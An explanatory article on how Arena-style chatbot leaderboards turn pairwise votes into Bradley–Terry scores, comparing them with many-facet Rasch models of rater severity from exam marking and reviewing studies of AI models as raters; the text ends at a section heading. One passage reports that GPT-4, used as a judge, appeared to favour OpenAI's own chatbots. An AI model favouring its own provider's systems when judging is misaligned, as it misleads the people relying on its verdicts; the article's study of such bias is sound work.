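# Whose preferences do crowdsourced chatbot rankings measure?

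## How do votes become a chatbot ranking?

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI chatbots by quality. Many leaderboards use fixed sets of questions with known answers. Others use human preferences. People read answers from two chatbots and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each chatbot. The best known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which researchers at UC Berkeley opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026.

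In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out that published questions from fixed tests can leak into chatbots' training data, and that closed questions look little like the open-ended requests people make. For many of those requests, nobody can write down a correct answer. So the founders let visitors ask their own questions and judge the answers.

### The course of one vote

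Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site sends the request to two chatbots and shows both letters side by side, without the chatbots' names. The visitor can vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both if undecided. The names appear only after the vote, as Arena's *How It Works* describes. The site then picks a new pair of chatbots, even if the visitor stays in the same conversation. According to Arena's *FAQ*, one person may vote as often as they like, and only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

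The founders chose comparisons over marks out of ten because picking the better of two answers requires no grading rubric. With so many different people judging, Chiang and colleagues wrote, it is hard to set a rubric that everyone applies in the same way.

Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a July 2025 filter that removes conversations in which the visitor tries to make a chatbot reveal its identity (under 4% of votes), and another that removes some duplicate prompts (around 10%). In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, reasoning that they vote arbitrarily. Arena has also added a new source of votes. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of single-chatbot sessions into anonymous comparisons, and since May it has counted those votes. The prompts in these sessions are longer,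 harder and more often about programming.

### From votes to scores

Chatbot rankings are calculated using log-odds. If chatbot A beats chatbot B with probability p, A's odds of winning are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An even contest has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A chatbot that wins three times out of four has odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.1. Log-odds are convenient to add and subtract because they have no upper or lower limit.

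Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each chatbot a single score, written θ, and sets the log-odds that A beats B equal to the difference between the two scores. Written as a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

A computer then searches for the set of scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable. Chatbots that were never paired can still be compared through the opponents they share. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the score differences add up on the log scale, so the model predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1. Adding the same number to every score would not change any prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

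For display, Arena stretches the log-odds to the scale that chess players know from the Elo rating, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is then 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. In the text ranking of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 1,502. The gap of 25 points is 0.144 in log-odds, and the formula turns that into a probability of 0.536. In a hundred votes on this pair, the Google chatbot should therefore collect about 54 wins to the other's 46, with a tie counting as half a win for each. (Arena also adjusts its scores for the style of the answers, so the prediction holds for answers of similar style.)

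Differences at the top are small. First and fifteenth place in that ranking are 34 points apart, which corresponds to a 55% win rate for the leader. Granite 4.1 8B, a small chatbot from IBM, is much further down with 1,305 points, but it should still win about 22% of votes against the leader.

### Pairs, ties and margins of error

In its early months, the site more often paired chatbots of similar strength, because telling them apart takes the most votes. Public chatbots now typically have an equal chance of appearing, according to Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, though Arena reserves the right to adjust those chances. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of showing new and leading chatbots more often. At least one chatbot in every pair must be publicly available; the other may be an unreleased version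 that a developer is testing under a codename. To keep frequent pairings from dominating the result, Arena gives each vote less weight the more common its pairing is. A chatbot needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking.

The founders let a vote's outcome be any number between 0 and 1, and a tie counts as one half. A vote of "both are bad" adds no information beyond a tie, because the scale measures only differences between models and can't distinguish two excellent answers from two useless ones.

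Each score carries a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the score might change with a different random sample of votes. Arena used to compute these intervals by drawing thousands of votes at random from its records, recalculating the scores and measuring how much they changed. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same answer with far less computation. The interval's width depends mostly on the number of votes. A chatbot with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength would have a 95% interval of roughly 22 points either way, which is most of the distance between first and fifteenth place. With 100,000 votes, the interval would narrow to about 2 points either way.

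When chatbots' intervals overlap, their order is uncertain, so Arena prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst ranks the chatbot could hold. Arena defines the best rank as one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above the chatbot's. The worst is the rank it would hold if it were at the bottom of its interval and every rival were at the top of theirs.

### A formula without a voter

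The Bradley–Terry formula calculates the probability that a voter chooses chatbot A over chatbot B from two numbers, one for each chatbot. It includes nothing about the voter, so it treats voters as interchangeable. Under the model, a programmer in Bangalore and a retired teacher in Lyon who compare the same pair have the same chance of choosing A. If they vote differently, the model treats the difference as random, like different results from two tosses of the same coin.

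The scores don't show whether voters are indifferent or divided. If every voter is torn between A and B and picks each one half the time, the two chatbots get equal scores. They also get equal scores if half the voters always pick A and the other half always pick B, even though each chatbot is then clearly the better one for half the voters.

The ranking also depends on the mix of voters. In an invented example, programmers choose chatbot A over chatbot B 60% of the time, and everyone else chooses A 40% of the time. If programmers cast 70% of the votes, A wins 54% of them and leads by 28 rating points. If programmers cast 30%, A wins 46% and trails by 28 points, though neither chatbot has changed. With a million votes on the pair, the interval around each result would extend less than one point either side, even though the two results are 56 points apart. The interval accounts for chance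 variation among voters like those who took part, but not for how a different mix of voters would change the result.

Chiang and colleagues knew that the Bradley–Terry formula might not describe the votes exactly, and they computed the confidence intervals with a method that stays valid in large samples even when the formula is wrong. The scores are then the best summary, within that formula, of the average response to each pair of chatbots. The researchers wanted the scores to reflect a uniform distribution over pairs, so they reweighted the votes. They made no such adjustment for voters, so the average covers whoever chose to vote, in proportion to how often they voted. The calculation also treats each vote as an independent draw. If one person's votes resemble each other, a thousand votes from a hundred people hold less information than a thousand votes from a thousand people, and the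 intervals are too narrow even as a measure of sampling noise.

The ranking formula could account for differences between voters. When Arena began to count the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, it noticed that voters there favoured the answer on the left, and that a chatbot had an advantage if its developer had also made the chatbot used earlier in the conversation. Arena explains that it added a term to the formula for each effect and estimated its size from the votes. These terms describe the situation in which a person votes. Arena considers differences between voters only when it filters out anomalous users, and it treats everyone who remains as the same kind of judge.

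### Arena in late 2026

By January 2024, the ranking's founders had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, with 77% of the votes cast in English conversations. The text ranking of November 2026 covers 427 chatbots and 9,241,799 votes. Arena also has rankings for other uses, and in January 2026, when it was still called LMArena, it counted 50 million votes since May 2025 across text, images, video, search and web development. Arena says that tens of millions of people visit each month, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

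Arena is free for visitors and earns money from companies. Since September 2025 it has sold AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of how chatbots fare with its visitors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that annualized revenue from the service reached $100 million in June 2026, though Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the income is not recurring. Reuters put the company's valuation at $1.7 billion in January 2026, after a $150 million funding round. In October, the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla jointly led another round of $200 million, which valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

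The customers include the developers whose products the table ranks. Constantin writes that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how labs train chatbots and which ones they release. Arena has begun to publish rankings that rely less on votes, including one for AI agents that uses signals such as retries and expressions of disapproval. But the text ranking still relies mainly on votes between two anonymous answers.

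Some of Arena's competitors pay more attention to who is voting or where. HUMAINE, from the participant-recruitment company Prolific, samples people by demographic group. SEAL Showdown, from the data company Scale AI, lets readers break results down by type of user. The French government's Compar:IA collects comparisons mainly from French speakers.

### Whose average?

A pollster who asks a thousand people about an election wants to learn about a larger group, such as all eligible voters, and can check whether the thousand resemble it. Statisticians call the larger group the target population. For a chatbot ranking, it would be the people whose preferences the ranking should describe. That could be everyone who uses chatbots, the employees of a company that is about to buy one, the adults of a particular country, or the people who visit Arena.

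Arena's policy document sets which chatbots may enter, how often they appear and how many votes they need, but it does not specify a population of voters. The company describes its community as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and tells them that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes do make the scores more reliable, but they make the ranking more representative only if they bring the mix of voters closer to some group outside the site. Without a named group, nobody can check whether that happens.

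The prompts raise the same difficulty. Arena (2026) files 3,086,586 of the votes in the text ranking of 22 November, almost exactly a third, under software and IT services. That share may be too small for a software company choosing an assistant for its staff, and far too large for a ministry that wants to know which chatbot suits the general public. The same nine million votes could be weighted to suit either of them, perhaps with a different winner, but somebody first has to say whose preferences the ranking is supposed to measure.

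## How does educational testing separate a harsh marker from a weak essay?

The Bradley–Terry model has no term for the judge. Examination boards have long needed one, because an essay has no answer key and its mark depends partly on who reads it. Testing researchers use the word "rater" for anyone whose judgement is used as a measurement. They estimate how each rater tends to mark from the marks given, then correct the results.

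The Test of German as a Foreign Language (TestDaF) is an exam for foreigners who want to study at German universities. In its early sessions, two raters marked each essay independently, and the average of their marks put the candidate at level 3, 4 or 5, or below level 3. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed the April 2002 session and estimated that candidates 257 and 813 wrote equally well. But candidate 257 averaged 4.67, which meant level 5, and candidate 813 averaged 4.33, which meant level 4. One of 813's raters was the harshest of the 29 on the panel, and the other was a little harsher than average. Two very lenient raters gave candidate 504's essay an average of 4.50, enough for level 5, but raters of average severity would have given it about 4.03.

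### Severity, halo, drift and other habits

Severity is a rater's tendency to judge everything more harshly than other raters do, and leniency is its opposite. In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe chapter for language examiners, Eckes describes severity as the most common rater effect. A rater with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale, so the best and worst essays get marks that are too close together. A rater shows a halo effect when they mark several qualities separately but let an overall impression, or one striking quality, decide all the marks. For example, an essay with elegant sentences might also get a high mark for its argument.

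Raters can also change how they mark as they work, which testing researchers call drift. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford examined marks from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, a university-level exam for American school students. Some raters' accuracy changed as the marking went on, and others changed how they used the categories of the scale.

Differential rater functioning is severity that depends on whose work the rater is marking. Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, looked for it among the exam's raters. As a group, the raters were no harsher on one sex than on the other, but some raters gave boys' essays unexpectedly high or low marks. Eckes ran a similar check on TestDaF, where the essays carried the candidates' full names. Only one of 58 combinations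 of rater and sex showed a statistically significant effect, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Exam boards usually check their raters by having two of them mark the same essays and counting how often they agree. These counts can mislead, as they do for a TestDaF session from October 2001 that Eckes analyses in the Council of Europe chapter. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, one of the highest agreement rates on the panel, but they were the two harshest of its 18 raters. Rater 13 agreed with Rater 03 on only 5 of 21 essays. Rater 03 gave the other 16 a higher level, though the two raters put the essays in a broadly similar order. Most of their disagreement was a difference in severity, which a statistical model can estimate and remove.

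### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for tests with right and wrong answers. It sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the difficulty of the question. John Michael Linacre extended it in 1989 to tests that need raters. A facet is anything in the testing situation that affects the marks systematically, such as the candidates, the tasks or the raters, and the many-facet Rasch model gives each facet its own term:

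ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − β − α − τk

The left side is the log-odds that a candidate gets mark k rather than k−1. On the right, θ is the candidate's ability, β the difficulty of the task and α the severity of the rater. The threshold τk is how hard it is to move from mark k−1 to mark k. A scale with four levels has three thresholds. In the TestDaF writing exam of April 2002 they averaged −3.61, −0.13 and 3.73, so the step up to level 5 was much harder than the step up to level 3.

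Suppose the rater can only pass or fail the essay, and the single threshold is 0. A candidate of ability 1.0 attempts a task of difficulty 0. With a rater of severity 0.5, the log-odds of a pass are 1.0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, a probability of 62%. With a rater of severity −0.5, the log-odds are 1.5, a probability of 82%. To have an 82% chance with the harsher rater, the candidate would need an ability of 2.0.

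The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the rival chatbot's score replaces the difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best account for all the marks at once. It can then calculate a "fair score" for each candidate, the mark expected from a rater of average severity. Candidates 257 and 813 both have a fair score of 4.65.

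So far the model has a single severity for each rater, which applies equally to every candidate, task and marking criterion. An interaction term lets that severity vary. For example, subtracting a further quantity φ for each pair of rater and task allows a rater to be harsher on one task than the rater's overall severity and the task's difficulty would predict. Other interaction terms can pair raters with candidates, groups of candidates or marking criteria.

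In the October 2001 session, Rater 05 gave candidate 295 three marks that added up to 12, where the model predicted about 9.1. The interaction term for this pair was 3.57 log-odds units in the candidate's favour, but its standard error was 1.16 because it was based on only three marks. Only about 4% of the 611 combinations of rater and candidate deviated clearly from the model, roughly what chance alone would produce. Combinations of rater and marking criterion deviated more often, in 19% of cases in October 2001 and 38% in April 2002. A rater could be strict about grammar but lenient about whether the essay answered the question. A single severity score averages over the criteria, so it doesn't show these differences.

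### Why raters must overlap

If one rater marks only the essays from one school, and another rater marks only those from a second school, nobody can tell a harsh rater from a weak school. In the formula, adding 1 to the first rater's severity and to the ability of every pupil at the first school leaves the difference θ − α unchanged for every mark. The predicted probabilities therefore stay the same, and the marks fit both explanations equally well.

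If both raters mark some of the same essays, a consistent gap between their marks on those essays must come from the raters rather than the essays. Raters can also be linked indirectly, through a third rater who shares essays with each of them, much as two chatbots that were never paired can be compared through common opponents. Testing researchers call a set of marks "connected" when such links join all the raters, candidates and tasks.

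TestDaF needed few extra marks to connect its raters. In October 2001, two raters marked each of the 307 essays, and one rater also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Those 34 essays linked the whole panel, so the analysis could correct for some raters receiving weaker essays than others. Rater 10 and Rater 14 gave almost the same average mark, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 10 had received weaker essays. For essays of average quality, the model predicted an average mark of 3.94 from Rater 10 and 3.15 from Rater 14.

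Even with connected marks, a rater's severity can be measured only relative to the other raters. If the entire panel is too harsh, every fair score is too low, and the panel's own marks can't reveal it. An exam board can guard against this with benchmark essays whose proper marks it has already settled. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) examined whether having raters mark shared benchmark essays would link the raters more firmly and make drift easier to detect. A fixed essay that raters mark repeatedly serves as an anchor, because any change in its marks must come from the raters.

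### Checking whether a rater fits the model

A rater can be average in severity and still give erratic marks. Fit statistics measure this by comparing each mark with the one the model predicted. Suppose a pass counts as 1, a fail counts as 0, and the model gives an essay a 90% chance of passing. The expected mark is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A pass is then a third of a standard deviation above the expected mark, and a fail is three standard deviations below it. Squaring these gives 0.11 for a pass and 9 for a fail. If a rater passes nine out of ten such essays, the squares average 1, the value the model predicts. Failing two would raise the average to 1.9, and passing all ten would lower it to 0.11.

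This plain average is called outfit, and a few bizarre marks can raise it sharply. A second statistic, infit, gives more weight to borderline essays, where the outcome is least certain, so it responds more to a persistent pattern of surprises. By Linacre's rule of thumb, values between 0.5 and 1.5 are acceptable for both. A high value suggests that the rater is inconsistent or has unusual standards. A low value means the marks are more predictable than they should be, possibly because of central tendency or halo, or because one rater copied another.

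All 29 raters of the April 2002 essays were within Linacre's limits. About a quarter had values below 0.7, and none was above 1.3. The raters were consistent, but each had a different standard, which is the easiest kind of disagreement to correct. Eckes cites the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommends that training aim to make each rater consistent, and that exam boards accept lasting differences in severity and compensate for them.

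The basic model can flag an inconsistent rater, but it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) drops that assumption. It multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by a discrimination term, which depends on the rater and the task and measures how sharply the rater's marks follow the quality of the work. If a candidate is one unit above a threshold, a rater with discrimination 1 gives the higher mark 73% of the time, and a rater with discrimination 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. In this model, a mark can also depend on the person or object that the rater judged just before, and discrimination can change as the rater gains practice or tires. Discrimination must be positive, so the model can describe a careless rater but not one who systematically prefers worse work.

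### How large are the differences?

The TestDaF raters were experienced teachers of German who had trained for the task and worked under regular monitoring. Even so, severity among the 29 who marked essays in April 2002 ranged over 4.26 log-odds units, about a third of the range of the candidates' abilities. If an average rater had an even chance of giving an essay the higher of two neighbouring levels, the harshest rater would have about a 10% chance of doing so and the most lenient about an 89% chance. The October 2001 panel had a similar range of 4.64 units.

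Most essays are not marked by such extreme raters, and averaging two raters' scores softens the effect. To measure the remaining effect, Eckes compared the levels that candidates received in April 2002 with the levels they would have received based on their fair scores. In writing, 183 of 1,359 candidates (13.5%) would have moved by one level, 140 of them down and 43 up. In speaking, 17.1% would have moved, nearly all of them up. TestDaF later began to award levels based on fair scores.

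Differences of this size are common where raters have to use judgement. Eckes cites a review by William Hoyt and Michael-David Kerns of 79 studies from many fields, in which raters' severity and their reactions to particular people together accounted for an average of 37% of the variance in ratings. Raters differ less when a task leaves less room for judgement. When ten raters marked short answers in a listening test, Eckes (2020) still found differences in severity, but they were smaller than is usual for essays or speech. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the people who vote have no training or marking guide.

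### AI systems as raters

Researchers have recently applied the many-facet Rasch model to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, acting as raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had already rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions per comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol put the same questions to nine language models. They kept the human estimates of how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was, and estimated each language model's severity on that human scale.

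In this study, a severe rater is less likely to judge a comment hateful. All nine language models were more lenient than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. When Sachdeva and Boudol extended this part of the study to 33 language models, the more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability.

The interaction terms showed that 30 of the 90 combinations of language model and question deviated significantly from what overall severity predicted. All nine language models applied the general label "hate speech" even more readily than predicted, but they were mostly less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment told an immigrant, with profanities, to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only 22% of the language models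 did. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that the language models read the questions about extreme hatred more literally than people do.

Severity also depended on which group a comment targeted, an effect called differential rater functioning. In 82 of 126 combinations of language model and target group, severity differed significantly from the model's overall level. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe. For one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it cut the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by almost half.

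Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, similarly audited AI essay markers. Twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on the 0–1,000 scale of the country's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each marked every essay three times. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below, a range of 219 points. Yet all twelve had a correlation with the human marks of between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a marker by its correlation would not reveal how harsh or lenient it was. On the English essays, the average marks of two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the eleven AI markers spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range across eleven markers will naturally exceed a gap between two, but the AI markers' spread was still 8 to 15 times as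 large when measured by standard deviation.

Differences in severity between AI markers accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Brazilian marks, and their disagreements about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Subtracting a marker's average severity does not remove those disagreements. Sunkavalli tried this correction on one of the harshest markers, using 100 essays with human marks and a pass mark of 600. Before the correction, the marker failed 56% of all essays despite a passing human mark. The correction reduced that share to 10%, but the share of essays that passed despite a failing human mark rose from 1% to 16%.

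The audit also covered drift, which for an AI marker can happen as soon as a company releases a new version. All five version changes Sunkavalli tested shifted severity. The largest shift, between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, lowered the average mark by 133 points. Having both versions mark the same 20 anchor essays would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. A planned comparison suggested that AI markers might show more halo than trained people, but a later comparison on the same essays gave no sign of this, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

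Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and methods in advance, though the only evidence for the date is the author's own records. Two of the predictions failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change which AI markers agreed best with people. The test found no convincing change, but it could have detected only a large one. The second was that a new version could change severity without changing agreement with human marks, but in four of the five cases agreement changed as well. The Rasch model fitted poorly, with infit values between 0.11 and 0.78, because the five marks an AI gave to one essay were too similar. Sunkavalli therefore checked the order of severity against simple averages, which gave the same order.

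People and AI raters can agree on quality and still find different things hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared the ratings that 8 people and 17 language models gave to 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each group and measured how far the ratings differed from its predictions. Quality estimates from the three human experts and the seven largest language models had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of the differences from the predictions had a correlation of only 0.09. Language models had particular trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent.

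Sachdeva and Boudol, Sunkavalli, and Cong and colleagues all used rating scales, on which a harsh rater gives lower marks than a lenient one. None of them used Arena's method, in which people choose between two answers. With that method, a harsh voter and a lenient voter who both prefer answer A cast the same vote.

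## Which of these effects remain when a voter picks the better of two answers?

On Arena, the same voter reads both answers, so a voter's harshness applies equally to both chatbots and cancels out. Applying the many-facet Rasch model to a single vote shows which other rater effects cancel out and which can still affect the ranking.

### What cancels in a comparison

To apply the model to a vote, the chatbot takes the place of the examinee, the prompt replaces the task, and the voter replaces the rater. The value that a voter sees in chatbot A's answer is then:

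value of A's answer = θA − α − β + ω + λA + κA

As before, θA is chatbot A's score, α is the voter's severity and β is the prompt's difficulty. The other three terms are interactions. The voter-by-prompt term ω is the voter's extra leniency on this prompt, which would be negative for a lawyer who is strict about legal letters. The voter-by-model term λA is the voter's liking for chatbot A beyond what its score predicts. The prompt-by-model term κA is how much better chatbot A does on this prompt than its score predicts.

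The value of chatbot B's answer has the same form, with θB, λB and κB. The terms α, β and ω are identical for both answers, because one person is reading two answers to one prompt. Subtracting B's value from A's removes them:

value of A's answer − value of B's answer = (θA − θB) + (λA − λB) + (κA − κB)

Suppose A has a score of 1.0 and B has 0.6, the prompt has a difficulty of 0.3, and all the interactions are zero. A voter of severity 0.5 values the answers at 0.2 and −0.2. A more lenient voter, of severity −0.5, values them at 1.2 and 0.8. A's lead is 0.4 for both voters, so both are equally likely to pick A.

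If the TestDaF raters had picked the better of two essays instead of marking each one, their severity would not have affected the results. Voters can also become harsher over the years without changing the results, as long as their tastes and attention stay the same. An exam board can use overlap between raters to estimate their severity from marks, but no amount of overlap between voters would reveal severity from choices, because the predicted probabilities are the same whatever the severity.

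Some other habits of exam raters are hard to see in a vote. A voter gives one overall verdict, so nobody can tell whether a single striking quality decided it, as in a halo effect. Central tendency requires a scale with a middle, which a choice between two answers lacks, although a "tie" button gives cautious voters something similar.

### What remains

Two more things influence the vote itself. One is the voter's discrimination, written a, which measures how sharply the voter's choices follow the difference in value. The other is position bias, written π, a preference for the answer on one side of the screen. It is positive if A is on the side the voter favours and negative if B is. The full formula is:

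log-odds of picking A = a × [(θA − θB) + (λA − λB) + (κA − κB)] + π

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which a is 1 and everything except θA − θB is zero. With a score gap of 0.4, different voters would behave as follows:

| Voter | Log-odds of picking A | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Average voter | 0.4 | 60% |
| Voter one unit harsher than average | 0.4 | 60% |
| Voter whose taste shifts the gap by −0.8 | −0.4 | 40% |
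| Voter with discrimination 2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Voter with discrimination 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% |

A voter with discrimination −1, who tends to prefer whatever most people like less, would also pick A 40% of the time. Votes on this pair alone couldn't distinguish that voter from one who simply likes B. On other pairs, only the contrary voter would go against the common ranking, so telling the two apart takes many votes from the same person.

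Careless voters discriminate poorly between answers, which pulls every win rate towards 50% and narrows the gaps between chatbots. The order stays the same if these voters see the same mix of pairs as everyone else. An unusual taste, however, can reverse the order of two chatbots if many voters share it.

The prompt-by-model term is difficult to estimate for any single prompt, because Arena's visitors write their own prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes a public set of Arena votes, notes that the same prompt almost never goes to more than one pair of chatbots. If a chatbot does unexpectedly well on one prompt, researchers can't distinguish its advantage there from chance. They can estimate its average advantage over many prompts of one kind, such as programming questions. A chatbot's overall score includes its average advantage over whatever prompts people happened to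 write.

Position bias barely changes the scores if each chatbot appears equally often on each side. Suppose a voter favours the left side by 0.5 log-odds units. With the same score gap of 0.4, this voter picks A 71% of the time when it is on the left and about 48% when it is on the right. The average is 59%, just below the 60% of an unbiased voter. If A appeared on the left more often than on the right, its score would be too high.

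In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) propose a ranking method that divides the rater effects in much the same way. Their formula for choices adds position bias and each judge's "affinity" for each chatbot, which is the same as the voter-by-model interaction, to the Bradley–Terry model. Severity appears only in their second formula, a many-facet Rasch model for marks on a scale. The two formulas share the chatbots' scores, so a ranking can use choices and marks together. Neither formula has a discrimination term.

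Katoch and colleagues tried the method on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, using verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4. They estimated that GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's own chatbots by 0.411 log-odds units, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% win rate. It also favoured the answer shown second, by 0.165, and longer answers, by 0.163 for each standard deviation of length. Correcting for these effects reversed the order of about a tenth of all pairs of chatbots in the ranking.

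These figures describe an AI judge rather than human voters, and the affinity estimate is doubtful. If GPT-4 is the only judge, we can't tell whether it favours OpenAI's chatbots or those chatbots are better. Removing favouritism should also lower the scores of the chatbots that benefited from it, but Katoch and colleagues report that chatbots from the judge's own provider received the largest upward corrections. In their simulations with 30 chatbots, the corrected method usually needed fewer comparisons to recover the true ranking. But they compared it with plain win rates and average marks, which are weaker than the Bradley–Terry model Arena uses.

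Arena makes two corrections of this kind for the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. The first is for position. Voters there favour the answer on the left, whereas GPT-4 favoured the second answer, so a correction estimated for one kind of judge may be wrong for another. The second, for a shared developer, resembles affinity, but Arena estimates one value for all voters rather than one for each.

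### How severity returns

A voter's severity cancels out only when the voter has to choose one answer. A voter who picks "both are bad" is judging the answers against their own standard, like a teacher failing two essays. LMArena told its voters that they may sometimes find that both responses "aren't up to your standards", and that the decision was theirs.

Suppose a voter decides whether each answer is acceptable, independently of the other, and the log-odds of accepting an answer equal the chatbot's score minus the voter's severity. A and B again have scores of 1.0 and 0.6. A voter of severity 0 rejects A's answer 27% of the time, B's 35% of the time, and both about 10% of the time. A voter of severity 1 rejects A's answer 50% of the time, B's 60% of the time, and both about 30% of the time. If they also had to pick the better answer, each voter would still pick A 60% of the time.

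A prompt that is one unit harder would have exactly the same effect as a voter who is one unit harsher. So if "both are bad" votes become more common, the voters may be harsher, the prompts may be harder, or the chatbots may be worse. A voter's strictness about one kind of request also affects these votes, because the voter-by-prompt term no longer cancels.

People who vote "both are bad" on Arena don't also say which answer they preferred, so the site uses only votes for one of the two answers as evidence of which chatbot people prefer.

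### How platforms count rejected pairs

A ranking program needs a rule for votes with no winner. A Hugging Face discussion thread, *Human level representation?*, quotes ranking code that counted both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each chatbot. A participant suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss for both chatbots against an imaginary perfect AI, which would record that both answers fell short. In terms of the testing model, the imaginary AI's strength would correspond to the voters' standard and would rise if they became harsher.

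The half-win rule makes the score gap depend on how often voters pick a winner. Suppose A wins 66.5% of the decisive votes against B, and 65% of all votes are decisive. A's average result is then 0.65 × 0.665 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.607, a lead of about 76 rating points. If voters become harsher and only 50% of votes are decisive, A's average result falls to 0.5825 and its lead shrinks to about 58 points, although it still wins 66.5% of the decisive votes. Counting only decisive votes would give A a lead of about 119 points in both cases.

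If every gap between chatbots shrinks in proportion, their order stays the same. But chatbots collect votes at different times, and the share of votes that are decisive can differ between those times. Suppose chatbots A and C each win 66.5% of decisive votes against B, but 65% of votes were decisive when A met B and 50% when C met B. A would score 18 points above C, which is more than half the distance between first and fifteenth place in the text ranking of November 2026. In a real ranking, votes against other opponents would probably reduce this error, especially votes between A and C.

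Arena doesn't explain in its FAQ or changelog how the current formula counts "both are bad" votes. The changelog goes back to July 2025 and lists no change to the old rule, so Arena probably still treats these votes as ties. Votes from inserted comparisons are all decisive. Visitors can skip these comparisons, and Arena leaves the skipped ones out. Under the half-win rule, a pair of chatbots with more votes from inserted comparisons would tend to appear further apart.

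Other projects treat rejected pairs in different ways. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on ranking AI agents, describes a platform that stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it contains information about quality. The ranking counts it as a tie because the voter expressed no preference. *CoArena* also mentions the option of adding a parameter for how readily people declare a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab codes "both bad" as 0 in its copy of the Arena data, the same value as a loss. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model directly to those codes would give one of the two rejected chatbots a win.

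Votes without a winner might still be useful if they showed that two chatbots were equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of Arena votes, 30–40% of which were draws. They predicted each vote in order from the chatbots' scores so far, then updated the scores. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions slightly. For the Bradley–Terry model on comparisons of search chatbots, the share of correct predictions rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of votes at random brought no such improvement.

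Tang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rate how difficult and how subjective 3,000 prompts were. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' scores made almost no difference. Draws therefore seem to depend more on the prompt than on whether the chatbots are equally good. But the study puts all draws in one category, so it can't show whether "both are bad" votes follow the same pattern as ties. They may not, since two good answers to an easy prompt should lead to a tie rather than a "both are bad" vote.

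### Harsher verdicts on unchanged chatbots

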